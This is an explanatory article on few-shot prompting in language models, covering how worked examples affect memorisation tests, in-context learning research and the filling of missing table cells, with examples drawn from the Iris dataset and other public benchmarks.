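# Few-shot prompting in structured completion and in memorisation tests of language models

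## What few-shot prompts, structured completion and memorisation tests are

A few-shot prompt is an input to a language model that contains worked examples before the item the model must answer. Each worked example, also called a demonstration, shows an input and its correct output. A prompt with k demonstrations is called k-shot, so one with none is zero-shot. People use few-shot prompts for many tasks, including structured completion, which means supplying the missing part of data that has a fixed form, such as a table cell, a row of a data file or a database record. Researchers also use them in memorisation probes, which are tests that prompt or score a model to find out whether it has memorised a given text or dataset. A model often scores higher on such a probe when the prompt contains examples, though memory is not always the reason.

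### How a language model continues a text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce a longer text, the software picks one of these words, adds it to the input and runs the model again. After "all", the most probable word is "the", at 0.77.

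Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

Researchers can also use the same probabilities to score a text that the model did not write. In the example, "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This product becomes extremely small for a long text, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here, −0.82 for "all" and −0.26 for "the" add up to −1.08, which is the log-likelihood of the text. The closer it is to zero, the higher the probability the model assigns to the text.

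Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Further training on instructions and suitable responses turns it into a chat model. The difference matters for any test because a base model may continue an instruction instead of following it. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early model that received the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" and went on with "The small dog crossed the road." Chat models can make the opposite mistake and respond to a text they are meant to continue. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of texts to continue. Unless an instruction asked for a continuation, the chat models tended to analyse or summarise the passage, or to answer questions about it.

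Worked examples in a prompt can change a model's answers without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only for that prompt.

### One table, two prompts

The Iris dataset is a public table of 150 flowers, with four measurements and a species name for each. It is among the tables that Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) used in *Elephants Never Forget*, a study of whether language models have memorised well-known datasets. Here are three of its rows as a CSV file, a plain text file with commas between the values:

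```
sepal_length,sepal_width,petal_length,petal_width,species
4.6,3.1,1.5,0.2,Iris-setosa
5.9,3.2,4.8,1.8,Iris-versicolor
4.7,3.2,1.3,0.2,Iris-setosa
```

And here are the same rows as "feature = value" text:

```
sepal_length = 4.6, sepal_width = 3.1, petal_length = 1.5, petal_width = 0.2, species = Iris-setosa
sepal_length = 5.9, sepal_width = 3.2, petal_length = 4.8, petal_width = 1.8, species = Iris-versicolor
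sepal_length = 4.7, sepal_width = 3.2, petal_length = 1.3, petal_width = 0.2, species = Iris-setosa
```

Bordt and colleagues used both forms. The CSV form suits a test of verbatim memory because most public tables circulate as CSV files, which are ordinary text and can end up in training data. The researchers used the longer form, which puts each column name beside its value, when they asked models to predict a label.

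Suppose that the species in the last row is missing. A zero-shot prompt for it could be:

```
Give the species of the iris flower.
sepal_length = 4.7, sepal_width = 3.2, petal_length = 1.3, petal_width = 0.2, species =
```

The 2-shot version puts two completed rows in front:

```
Give the species of the iris flower.
sepal_length = 4.6, sepal_width = 3.1, petal_length = 1.5, petal_width = 0.2, species = Iris-setosa
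sepal_length = 5.9, sepal_width = 3.2, petal_length = 4.8, petal_width = 1.8, species = Iris-versicolor
sepal_length = 4.7, sepal_width = 3.2, petal_length = 1.3, petal_width = 0.2, species =
```

The file has "Iris-setosa" in this cell. Given the zero-shot prompt, a model might well answer "setosa" or write a sentence about the flower, and a strict comparison with the file would count either as wrong. The 2-shot prompt shows how the label is spelled and where to stop. But it also includes the correct label, in a row whose measurements are very close to those of the flower in question. A correct answer to the 2-shot prompt is therefore easier to produce and weaker evidence of memorisation.

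With a base model, examples can replace the instruction altogether. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in a contest where models had to supply facts without looking anything up. Their prompts consisted of finished lines such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", followed by an unfinished one, "The total area of Vygozero is". With these prompts, the base version of one model scored 0.684 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the chat version, given detailed instructions and its own examples, scored 0.568. The difference in prompts does not explain the whole gap, because in a smaller trial on areas alone, the base version got 88 per cent right and the chat version 58 per cent with the same unfinished lines. A test may therefore recover facts from one version of a model that it cannot recover from another.

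Examples that get a base model to do a task can also steer its answers. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), researchers asked models to list four properties of a concept. With an instruction and one example, more than half of the base models' outputs were in the wrong form, so the researchers used three examples. When they chose the two added examples to stress one category of property, the base models' answers shifted towards that category by about 6 to 8 percentage points, and the chat models' answers by about 3 to 4.

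### Memorisation and the prefix-suffix test

Memorisation here means information about a particular training text, stored in the weights, that makes the model give that text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting a model to output a memorised text by prompting it. A model can have memorised a text that no prompt reliably extracts, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. A text that was in the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member. Contamination is the presence of evaluation data, or close copies of it, in the training data. It does not imply memorisation, since a model may retain little of a table that occurred once among billions of documents. Bordt and colleagues treat memorisation as the extreme case of contamination, where a dataset recurs so often in training that the model can consistently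 generate it.

The usual memorisation test splits a text in two, gives the model the beginning (the prefix), and compares the model's continuation under greedy decoding with the real remainder (the suffix). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives a standard definition, in which a string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data include the line "My phone number is 555-6789", the number is extractable if greedy decoding produces "555-6789" from the prefix "My phone number is". Testers choose the lengths, for instance 32 tokens for each part. With a CSV file, the prefix can be several consecutive rows and the suffix the next row.

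Exact match is a strict criterion, because the whole suffix fails if a single correct token narrowly loses to another. The alternative is to compute the log-likelihood of the true suffix. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) count a 32-token suffix as extractable if its log-likelihood is above −16, or −0.5 per token on average. At that threshold, a typical token has a probability of about 0.61, but the whole suffix has a probability of only about one in nine million. Random sampling would therefore almost never produce such a suffix, although greedy decoding might.

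Satvaty and colleagues tested whether other text in the prompt affects the result. They scored 50,000 passages of web text on three chat models, first with the prefix alone and then with a related or unrelated document in front of it. Passages far above the threshold nearly always stayed above it. Those close to the threshold often crossed it. Most of these stopped being extractable, but some became extractable only with the added document. The documents were not worked examples, but worked examples would probably shift borderline results too, since they are also added text.

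A model can complete a text verbatim without having trained on that exact text, for instance because the training data contained a near-copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the 50-token sequences that it could complete exactly, deleted these from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. After a stricter deletion that also removed partial matches, a retrained model completed about 1 per cent. Some of the surviving sequences had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others were easy to predict. The researchers also showed that training data can be built to make a model complete a chosen text that the data do not contain. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated this in *Train Once, Answer All* with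 a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which completed 74.4 per cent of the experiment's sequences although none had occurred verbatim in its training. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish completion, where the model only has to output the text, from extraction, which also requires proof that the text was in the training data.

### Where a correct completion can come from

All memorisation tests that rely on completion are hard to interpret, because the tester sees whether the output matches the file, but several different causes can lead to the same result. The table below gives a small example of each cause.

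| Cause | What the model receives | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the dataset | `6,148,72,35,0,33.6,` (a patient in a public diabetes table) | `0.627`, correct |
| A regularity in the data | `invoice = 1041, 1042, 1043,` | `1044`, correct |
| Copying from the prompt | two worked examples ending in `petal_width = 0.2`, then `petal_width =` | `0.2`, correct |
| General knowledge | `country = France, capital =` | `Paris`, correct |
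| Task not attempted | `4.7,3.2,1.3,0.2,` | "These look like measurements of a flower.", wrong |

The diabetes row is the most convincing evidence of memorisation. The missing number is a score for the patient's family history, given to three decimal places, and it can't be worked out from the values before it. One correct completion might be luck, but Bordt and colleagues consider it strong evidence if a model consistently reproduces even a few rows of this table.

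A model can complete the invoice number without having memorised it. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) call this reconstruction. The model continues a repeating or counting pattern, and can exactly complete a sequence that never appeared in its training data. Small models can do this too. Across the models they compared, which ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the amount of reconstructed text barely rose with size. Real tables have less obvious regularities. Many rows of Iris are near-duplicates, and Bordt and colleagues note that a model may therefore complete some of them by chance or by prediction. Researchers can correct for this by running the same test on matched controls, which are sequences of the same source, form and length that were not in the training data.

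Cooper and colleagues gave a chat model 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it, and told it to repeat them. It reproduced both groups at the same rate, so repeating a passage from the prompt is not evidence of memorisation. A few-shot prompt whose examples happen to contain the missing value, as the 2-shot Iris prompt does, also lets the model copy the answer.

General knowledge is harder to separate from memory of a particular table, because it too comes from the training data. The capital of France appears in countless texts, so a model that fills in "Paris" may never have been trained on the table under test. A table of countries and capitals is therefore a poor choice for a memorisation test, however high the model scores.

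A tester could easily misread the wrong answer in the last row of the table. A chat model that comments on the numbers has not tried to complete the row, so its score of zero doesn't show that the row is missing from its weights. Cooper and colleagues stress that even a failed attempt is not evidence that the row was absent from the training data. Getting a model to attempt the task is called elicitation, and this is the legitimate reason for putting worked examples in a memorisation probe. When Bordt and colleagues tested chat models on a table of incomes, they told the models to act as an autocomplete bot and showed them completed extracts from two other tables, one of flowers and one of Californian housing. These examples demonstrate the task without revealing any row of the table under test. Examples from the same table would also have shown the model typical values and any pattern in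 the rows, so a higher score could have come from either the demonstration or this extra information.

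## What worked examples change in a model's answer

Worked examples give a model information about both the task and the answer, and since 2020 researchers have tried to separate the two. Most of their experiments used question answering, translation or classification instead of tables, but a 2-shot Iris prompt also contains both kinds of information.

### GPT-3 with no, one and many examples

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, measured how much examples helped GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. They ran each task with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as the prompt could hold, usually between 10 and 100. The examples came at random from the task's training set. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

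| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: factual questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions: factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Winograd: what a pronoun refers to | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

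The two question sets test recall, because GPT-3 had to answer from its weights without consulting documents. Its score on WebQuestions almost tripled when the prompt included worked examples, although these were other questions with their own answers. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the expected style of answer, were unlike GPT-3's training text. If so, the examples helped the model express facts it already held, and a zero-shot test alone would have badly underestimated how much it knew.

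In LAMBADA, nothing in the passage indicates to a base model that the next word should be the last, so the model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Each example in GPT-3's few-shot prompt was a sentence with a blank at the end, followed by an arrow and the missing word. GPT-3 could infer from these examples that it should write exactly one word. A single example did worse than none, perhaps because the model needs several to recognise the pattern. The format also lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 per cent.

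In the symbol task, the model had to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". This task is unlikely to have appeared in GPT-3's training data, so Brown and colleagues took the gain as a sign that the model had learned something from the prompt, though they could not rule out that the data contained similar text. Examples made almost no difference to the last two tasks in the table. GPT-3 already did well on Winograd without them, and it could not restore reversed words with any number of examples.

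### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, objected to interpreting such gains as learning. They argued that a few sentence pairs cannot teach a model French, so the examples in a translation prompt must mainly tell it which of its existing skills to use. They tested this on Babbage and Curie, two smaller GPT-3 models, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Their simplest prompt labelled the source sentence "French:" and ended with "English:". With no examples, Curie scored 33.3 on this prompt, compared with 27.9 on a 10-shot prompt in Brown and colleagues' format. Adding ten examples to the simple prompt raised the score only to 33.4. Adding one example lowered it to 27.6, because the model tended to read the example as part of a continuous story.

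This evidence is thin. It covers only one task, and Babbage did slightly better with the 10-shot prompt (25.1) than with the simple one (23.5). Brown and colleagues had also reported 38.3 with 64 examples for what was probably the same model as Curie, a higher score than Reynolds and McDonell got with any prompt they tried.

If examples mainly identify the task, wrong labels in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 examples per prompt and six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same task, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels mostly kept their advantage over prompts without examples.

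Changing other parts of the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse. If the same holds for the 2-shot Iris prompt, the model gains more from seeing "Iris-setosa", spelled as in the file, after four measurements than from that label being correct for them.

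Some results differ from the averages. Random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. Most of the models were also small, and Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that size changes the result. They distinguished task recognition from task learning and measured each on 16 classification datasets with three families of base models. They isolated recognition by using random labels, so that the pairing of inputs and labels carried no information. To isolate learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers or letters, reassigned for every prompt. "Positive" might be 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next, so a model could answer only by working out the assignment from the examples.

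With random labels, scores stayed flat as the models grew and as the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With the arbitrary labels, small models gained little from more examples, while large ones kept improving. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT-66B matched their own scores with the ordinary, correct labels. The improvement was weaker on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

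A large model may even follow examples that contradict what it learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, while small models hardly changed their answers. Training on instructions made models more resistant to the reversed labels. Accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent for Google's PaLM, but its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, did not fall clearly below guessing. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 1,000 test prompts per dataset and again found larger models more affected, with or without instruction training.

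When examples raise a small model's score on a memorisation probe, they have probably just helped it recognise the task. A large model may also have learned from the sample rows how the last column depends on the others, so its higher score is weaker evidence of memorisation.

### How a model copies from earlier rows

Part of this ability comes from a simple mechanism inside models. A language model's layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the prompt, and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next.

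The Iris rows show how this works:

```
4.6,3.1,1.5,0.2,Iris-setosa
5.9,3.2,4.8,1.8,Iris-versicolor
4.7,3.2,1.3,0.2,
```

Suppose for simplicity that each number, comma and label is one token. An attention head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the tokens just before it, so "Iris-setosa" in the top row is marked as following "0.2" and a comma. The prompt ends with "0.2" and a comma. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to "Iris-setosa" because its record matches, and makes it more likely as the next token. The simplest version of this circuit records only one preceding token, which here would always be a comma, but Olsson and colleagues' definition includes heads that match on several recent tokens.

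The answer is correct, but the same mechanism can also lead to errors. When the model has read only as far as "4.7,3.2," in the last row, the closest match is "3.2," in the row above, which is followed by 4.8. An induction head would therefore favour 4.8, but the file has 1.3.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice and looking for heads that help it repeat the sequence. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot have memorised the sequence. They also propose that some heads match tokens that are only similar. With such heads, a model could copy the label from a row ending in 0.2 to a row ending in 0.3.

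"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that induction heads account for most in-context learning. It measures in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, since a model that uses its context well should find the later token easier. This difference grew suddenly early in training, when induction heads formed. Changes to the model's design that shifted one of these events also shifted the other. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

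Later work adds direct evidence for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial token sequences in which the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted at chance level, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but still better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This supports the account for repeated patterns in a prompt, but it is weaker evidence about how a model recognises from two examples that it should fill in a table.

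### Examples as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) offers an account of that recognition. Documents are coherent, so a page of short biographies keeps giving names, nationalities and occupations. To predict such a page well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, which the paper calls the concept. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" makes one concept, a name followed by a nationality, far more probable than the others, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

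For a finite list of concepts, their formula for the answer is:

```
p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of
                     p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
```

The model's prediction is thus an average of the predictions that it would make under each concept, weighted by how probable the prompt makes that concept. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

```
p(concept | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)
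```

The last term is the prior, the probability of the concept before the model reads the prompt.

Suppose a chat model has received part of a data file and there are only two concepts, "continue the file" with a prior of 0.1 and "reply as an assistant" with a prior of 0.9. Suppose also that each completed example is ten times as likely under "continue the file" as under "reply as an assistant". The odds for "continue the file" start at 1 to 9. One example raises them to 10 to 9, a probability of 10/19, or about 0.53. A second example raises them to 100 to 9, a probability of 100/109, or about 0.92.

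We can use the same numbers to illustrate how examples can affect a memorisation score. We assume that a model that continues the file gets the missing value right with probability 0.6 if it has memorised the table and 0.05 if it has never seen it, and that a model that replies as an assistant never gets it right.

| Examples | Probability of "continue the file" | Correct, memorised table | Correct, unseen table |
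|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In this calculation the examples give no information about the missing value, yet two of them raise the score on the memorised table about ninefold. On 100 cells, the zero-shot probe would find about six correct values for the memorised table and perhaps one for the unseen table, a difference a tester could put down to luck. With two examples, the counts would be about 55 and 5. The third example adds little, because the model is already almost certain to continue the file. If a real score keeps rising with the tenth or twentieth row, the extra gain probably comes from what the rows reveal about the data. Pan and colleagues found that scores that depended only on recognising the task did not grow with more examples, which fits this account. But nobody knows the prior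 or the likelihood ratio for a real model, so the number of examples needed for full recognition has to be found by experiment.

Xie and colleagues prove more generally that, after n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the correct one is exp(n × r), where r is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per example. In the example above, r is the logarithm of one tenth, about −2.3, so each example divides the relative weight of "reply as an assistant" by ten. If r settles at a negative value, the relative weight of the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as n grows.

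The proof requires the evidence in each example to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's unnatural form, since ordinary biographies do not jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples help because they carry more evidence. A CSV file should be easier than the biographies because its rows also follow one another in ordinary files.

Xie and colleagues assume that training documents come from a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical process, and that the language model has learned their distribution perfectly. When they trained small models on artificial data of this kind, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. Real models fit the theory less well. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a learner's prediction after another example equal, on average,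 its current prediction. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the examples carries no information. The Bayesian account is therefore best treated as an approximate description of how examples shift a model from one task to another.

### Whether examples still help current models

Chat models follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, and they often don't need examples for reasoning problems. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), strong models given eight examples with written-out working usually did no better than with a zero-shot prompt, and sometimes did worse. The examples mainly helped the models match the expected output format.

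Reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, can do considerably worse with examples. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each problem, they retrieved the most similar ones from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with high-quality solutions. One such example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three lowered it by up to 35 per cent. Three examples lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 4 to 8 per cent.

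One cause was that models copied steps from the example. In one case, the example and the new problem both used the digits 1 to 8. The model copied the step of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22 and needed a different method. Copying could raise the score on a table of near-duplicate rows such as Iris. The models also failed to transfer useful methods. Wang and colleagues got better results when a model first extracted general lessons from an example and then solved the problem without seeing the example's solution, which raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34 to 48.

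*Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about altered versions of everyday situations, reports lower scores for nearly all the models it covers. DeepSeek-R1-0528 dropped from a perfect score to between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the rules of the situation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 0.89 to 0.67 on one set of rules. Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect.

Examples still help when the model has to find an unfamiliar structure in the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed a fruit name on each cell of a hidden grid and gave the model a list of fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring cells. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each worked example was a walk on a grid with a different arrangement of fruits, so the model could not copy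 an answer. The accuracy of three Qwen3 base models rose with the number of examples, up to 32, and gradually levelled off. Examples also improved results on ARC-AGI visual puzzles, on web navigation and on finding legal moves in the board game Othello.

Matsutani and colleagues then looked at why. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could identify which fruits were neighbours equally well with and without examples, so the models had a map of the grid either way. Erasing this map lowered the probability of the correct answer more in the few-shot prompts, which suggests that the examples had led the models to use it. The researchers add that other effects contributed too, such as the model learning to rule out some of the candidates. The unused information here came from the prompt, not the weights, but a model can also fail to use information stored in its weights when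 a memorisation test gives it no examples.

Examples also help when the model must choose from a fixed set of labels. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, gave 12 open models two classification tasks in Ukrainian, and ten of them produced usable answers. Examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on sorting news articles into seven topics, but by only 3.4 points on predicting the outcome of court cases. Mistral 7B went from 6.9 to 54.4 per cent on the news task. Its score without examples was lower than random guessing would give, so much of the gain may come from the model starting to answer with a valid label.

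Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that did worse with examples on both tasks, but the drop was five of 204 news articles and two of 196 court cases, which could easily be chance. When Ovcharov blocked the model's attention to the examples, it got seven more news articles right than it had with them. This difference is also small, and it comes from one model, run in a compressed version.

Few-shot prompts differ from zero-shot prompts in length as well as content, and in these tests they were five to eight times longer. Length alone could also affect a memorisation probe, as Satvaty and colleagues' test with unrelated documents suggests, and the ReCaLL and CoDeC tests use such effects of added text. To separate length from content, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured how far the model's internal state moved from its state under the zero-shot prompt.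 Random text produced 79 per cent of the shift that the real examples produced in Llama 3.3 70B, and 14 per cent in IBM's Granite 8B. Across the ten models, those that reacted more to the content of the examples tended to gain more from them, although the correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.50 without Granite. A tester can apply the same control to a memorisation probe. If random text of equal length raises the score as much as worked examples do, the gain did not come from the content of the examples.

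## Filling missing table cells from a few examples

Programs that fill missing database cells long predate large language models, and most need rules or training for each table. In *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?*, Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2022) tested whether the largest version of GPT-3 could fill missing cells in two public tables from a prompt alone. The model had to fill in the city in Restaurant, a table of restaurants, and the manufacturer in Buy, a table of retail products.

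### From a table row to a prompt

The researchers wrote each row as a list of column names and values, and ended with the name of the missing column and a question mark. One of their restaurant prompts reads:

```
Address: 26025 pacific coast hwy Phone number: 310/456-5733 City?
```

In their few-shot prompts, Narayan and colleagues put completed rows before the unfinished one. They used the same scheme for four other tasks, including error detection, where the model determines whether a cell is wrong, and entity matching, where it determines whether two records describe the same thing. In one error-detection example, the row "Country: Spain, City: Paris?" has the answer "Yes", meaning that the cell is wrong.

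For the main experiments, the researchers set aside a tenth of the labelled data, spent up to an hour per task studying GPT-3's mistakes on it, and wrote examples by hand to correct those mistakes. Ten such examples carry more information than ten random rows, because the researchers had looked at many other rows to write them.

### Scores with and without examples

These are the percentages of missing cells that each system filled correctly:

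| System | Restaurant (city) | Buy (manufacturer) |
|---|---|---|
| HoloClean, a statistical repair program | 33.1 | 16.2 |
| IMP, a smaller language model trained further on the task | 77.2 | 96.5 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, zero-shot | 70.9 | 84.6 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters, 10-shot | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, 10-shot | 88.4 | 98.5 |

With ten examples, the large GPT-3 model beat both specialised systems. Its percentages are consistent with test sets of only 86 restaurants and 65 products. If those were the sizes, the examples led to 15 more correct answers for restaurants and nine more for products, and GPT-3's lead over IMP on Buy was about one product.

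Examples made a much larger difference in error detection, measured by F1 scores, which combine the share of real errors that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the Adult table, the large GPT-3 found no errors without examples, scoring 0, but scored 99.1 with ten. On the Hospital table, its score rose from 6.9 to 97.8. The zero-shot prompt asked only whether a cell contained an error and gave no indication of what counts as one in that table. Ten examples were not always enough, since the 6.7-billion-parameter model also reached 99.1 on Adult but only 2.1 on Hospital.

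GPT-3 with ten examples matched or beat Ditto, a specialised system for entity matching, on four of seven datasets. It did worst on a set of software products from Amazon and Google, scoring 63.5 against Ditto's 75.6. Narayan and colleagues attribute this to the many product-specific identifiers in the descriptions, which rarely occur in ordinary text.

### What the examples supplied and what GPT-3 knew

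Without an example, the large GPT-3 model correctly answered "Malibu" for the restaurant above. Versions with 6.7 and 1.3 billion parameters answered "Torrance" and "Pacific Beach". Both answers are wrong, but both are places in California, so even the small models had inferred from the prompt that the answer should be a place. They lacked the knowledge, and an example showing the output format would not have supplied it. The paper also counts the large model's zip code for an address in Alabama as correct, although the code it prints, 32533, is in Florida.

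The examples could supply the table's naming conventions. The researchers sorted the test cells by how often the correct city occurred in the rows reserved for training smaller models. GPT-3, with examples in its prompt, correctly filled in every city that never occurred in those rows and 93.7 per cent of those that occurred more than ten times. It got none of the cities that occurred one to ten times, which included "West LA". A model cannot tell from an address in that part of Los Angeles that the table lists the city as "West LA", so it has to see the label somewhere. The 6.7-billion-parameter models got a quarter to a half of these cells right after further training on all the reserved rows. The groups of rarer cities probably contained only a few cells each, so the exact percentages mean little.

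Narayan and colleagues measured how the prompt's content affected entity matching, using up to 200 test pairs from each of three datasets. They did not repeat these trials for filling missing cells.

- **Choice of examples.** Random examples in place of the hand-written ones lowered F1 by 14.7 points on average. The loss was 8.9 points on a dataset of beers and 23.7 on products from Walmart and Amazon.
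- **Choice of columns.** Including every column, instead of only those that help to identify a product, cost 13.7 points.
- **Wording.** Asking whether two products were "equivalent" instead of "the same" moved the scores by 9.4 points on average, but on the Walmart and Amazon products the score rose.

*Using ChatGPT for Entity Matching* (2023) reports that stating general matching rules in the prompt can help as much as giving examples. For missing cells, a rule such as "use the manufacturer's full company name" might likewise replace several examples.

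### Random rows and similar rows

In *LDI*, Omidvartehrani and Rafiei (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Restaurant, Buy and two larger tables, Zomato and Phone. The missing value was each restaurant's location in Zomato and each mobile phone's brand in Phone. They removed a tenth of the values at random and averaged the scores over five runs.

Their method chooses both the columns and the example rows. It keeps a column if parts of its text appear with only one value of the missing column. In their example, the missing value is a restaurant's city. Phone numbers in Las Vegas share "702" and those in New York share "212", so the method keeps the phone number and drops the reviews. It then looks for complete rows that share long pieces of text with the incomplete one, and uses the most similar rows that have different cities. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. The zero-shot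 and random-row prompts contained all the columns.

| Table | Zero-shot | 3 random rows | 10 random rows | 3 similar rows | 10 similar rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Restaurant | 79.4 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Zomato | 14.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| Phone | 94.5 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

On the Zomato table, exact matching understated how close GPT-4o-mini's answers were. Without examples, the model matched 14.6 per cent of cells exactly, but it scored 65.7 for word overlap with the correct answers. It often gave part of the name, such as "HSR" where the table has "HSR Layout". Adding three random rows as examples corrected most of these errors.

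Random rows seem to have slightly lowered scores on Restaurant, though the difference is only about four cells per run and scores varied a lot between runs. Similar rows beat random ones on every table, but word overlap barely changed, so the gain came mainly from getting names exactly right. When the prompt for an LG product contained no other LG product, the model tended to answer "LG" instead of the table's "LG Electronics". A similar row was more likely to contain the full name, which the model could copy.

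Adding more rows can also make results worse. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, filled 76.6 per cent of the Zomato cells when given three random rows but 12.8 per cent when given ten. Zomato's rows are long, and Omidvartehrani and Rafiei think the model could no longer find the pattern in such a long prompt.

### Whether the test tables were in the training data

Narayan and colleagues write that models like GPT-3 have had no exposure to "the syntax of tabular data", but they report no test of this. The claim is unlikely to be true, since public web text contains many tables. The Restaurant and Buy benchmarks were also public before the experiment, so GPT-3 may have trained on copies of them.

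The scores cannot show whether GPT-3 memorised the file, because it could have learned from guides and reviews that the Malibu restaurant is in Malibu. Its failure on "West LA" is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the file should have produced the file's odd labels too. But this evidence comes from only a few cells, and the model may have memorised other rows.

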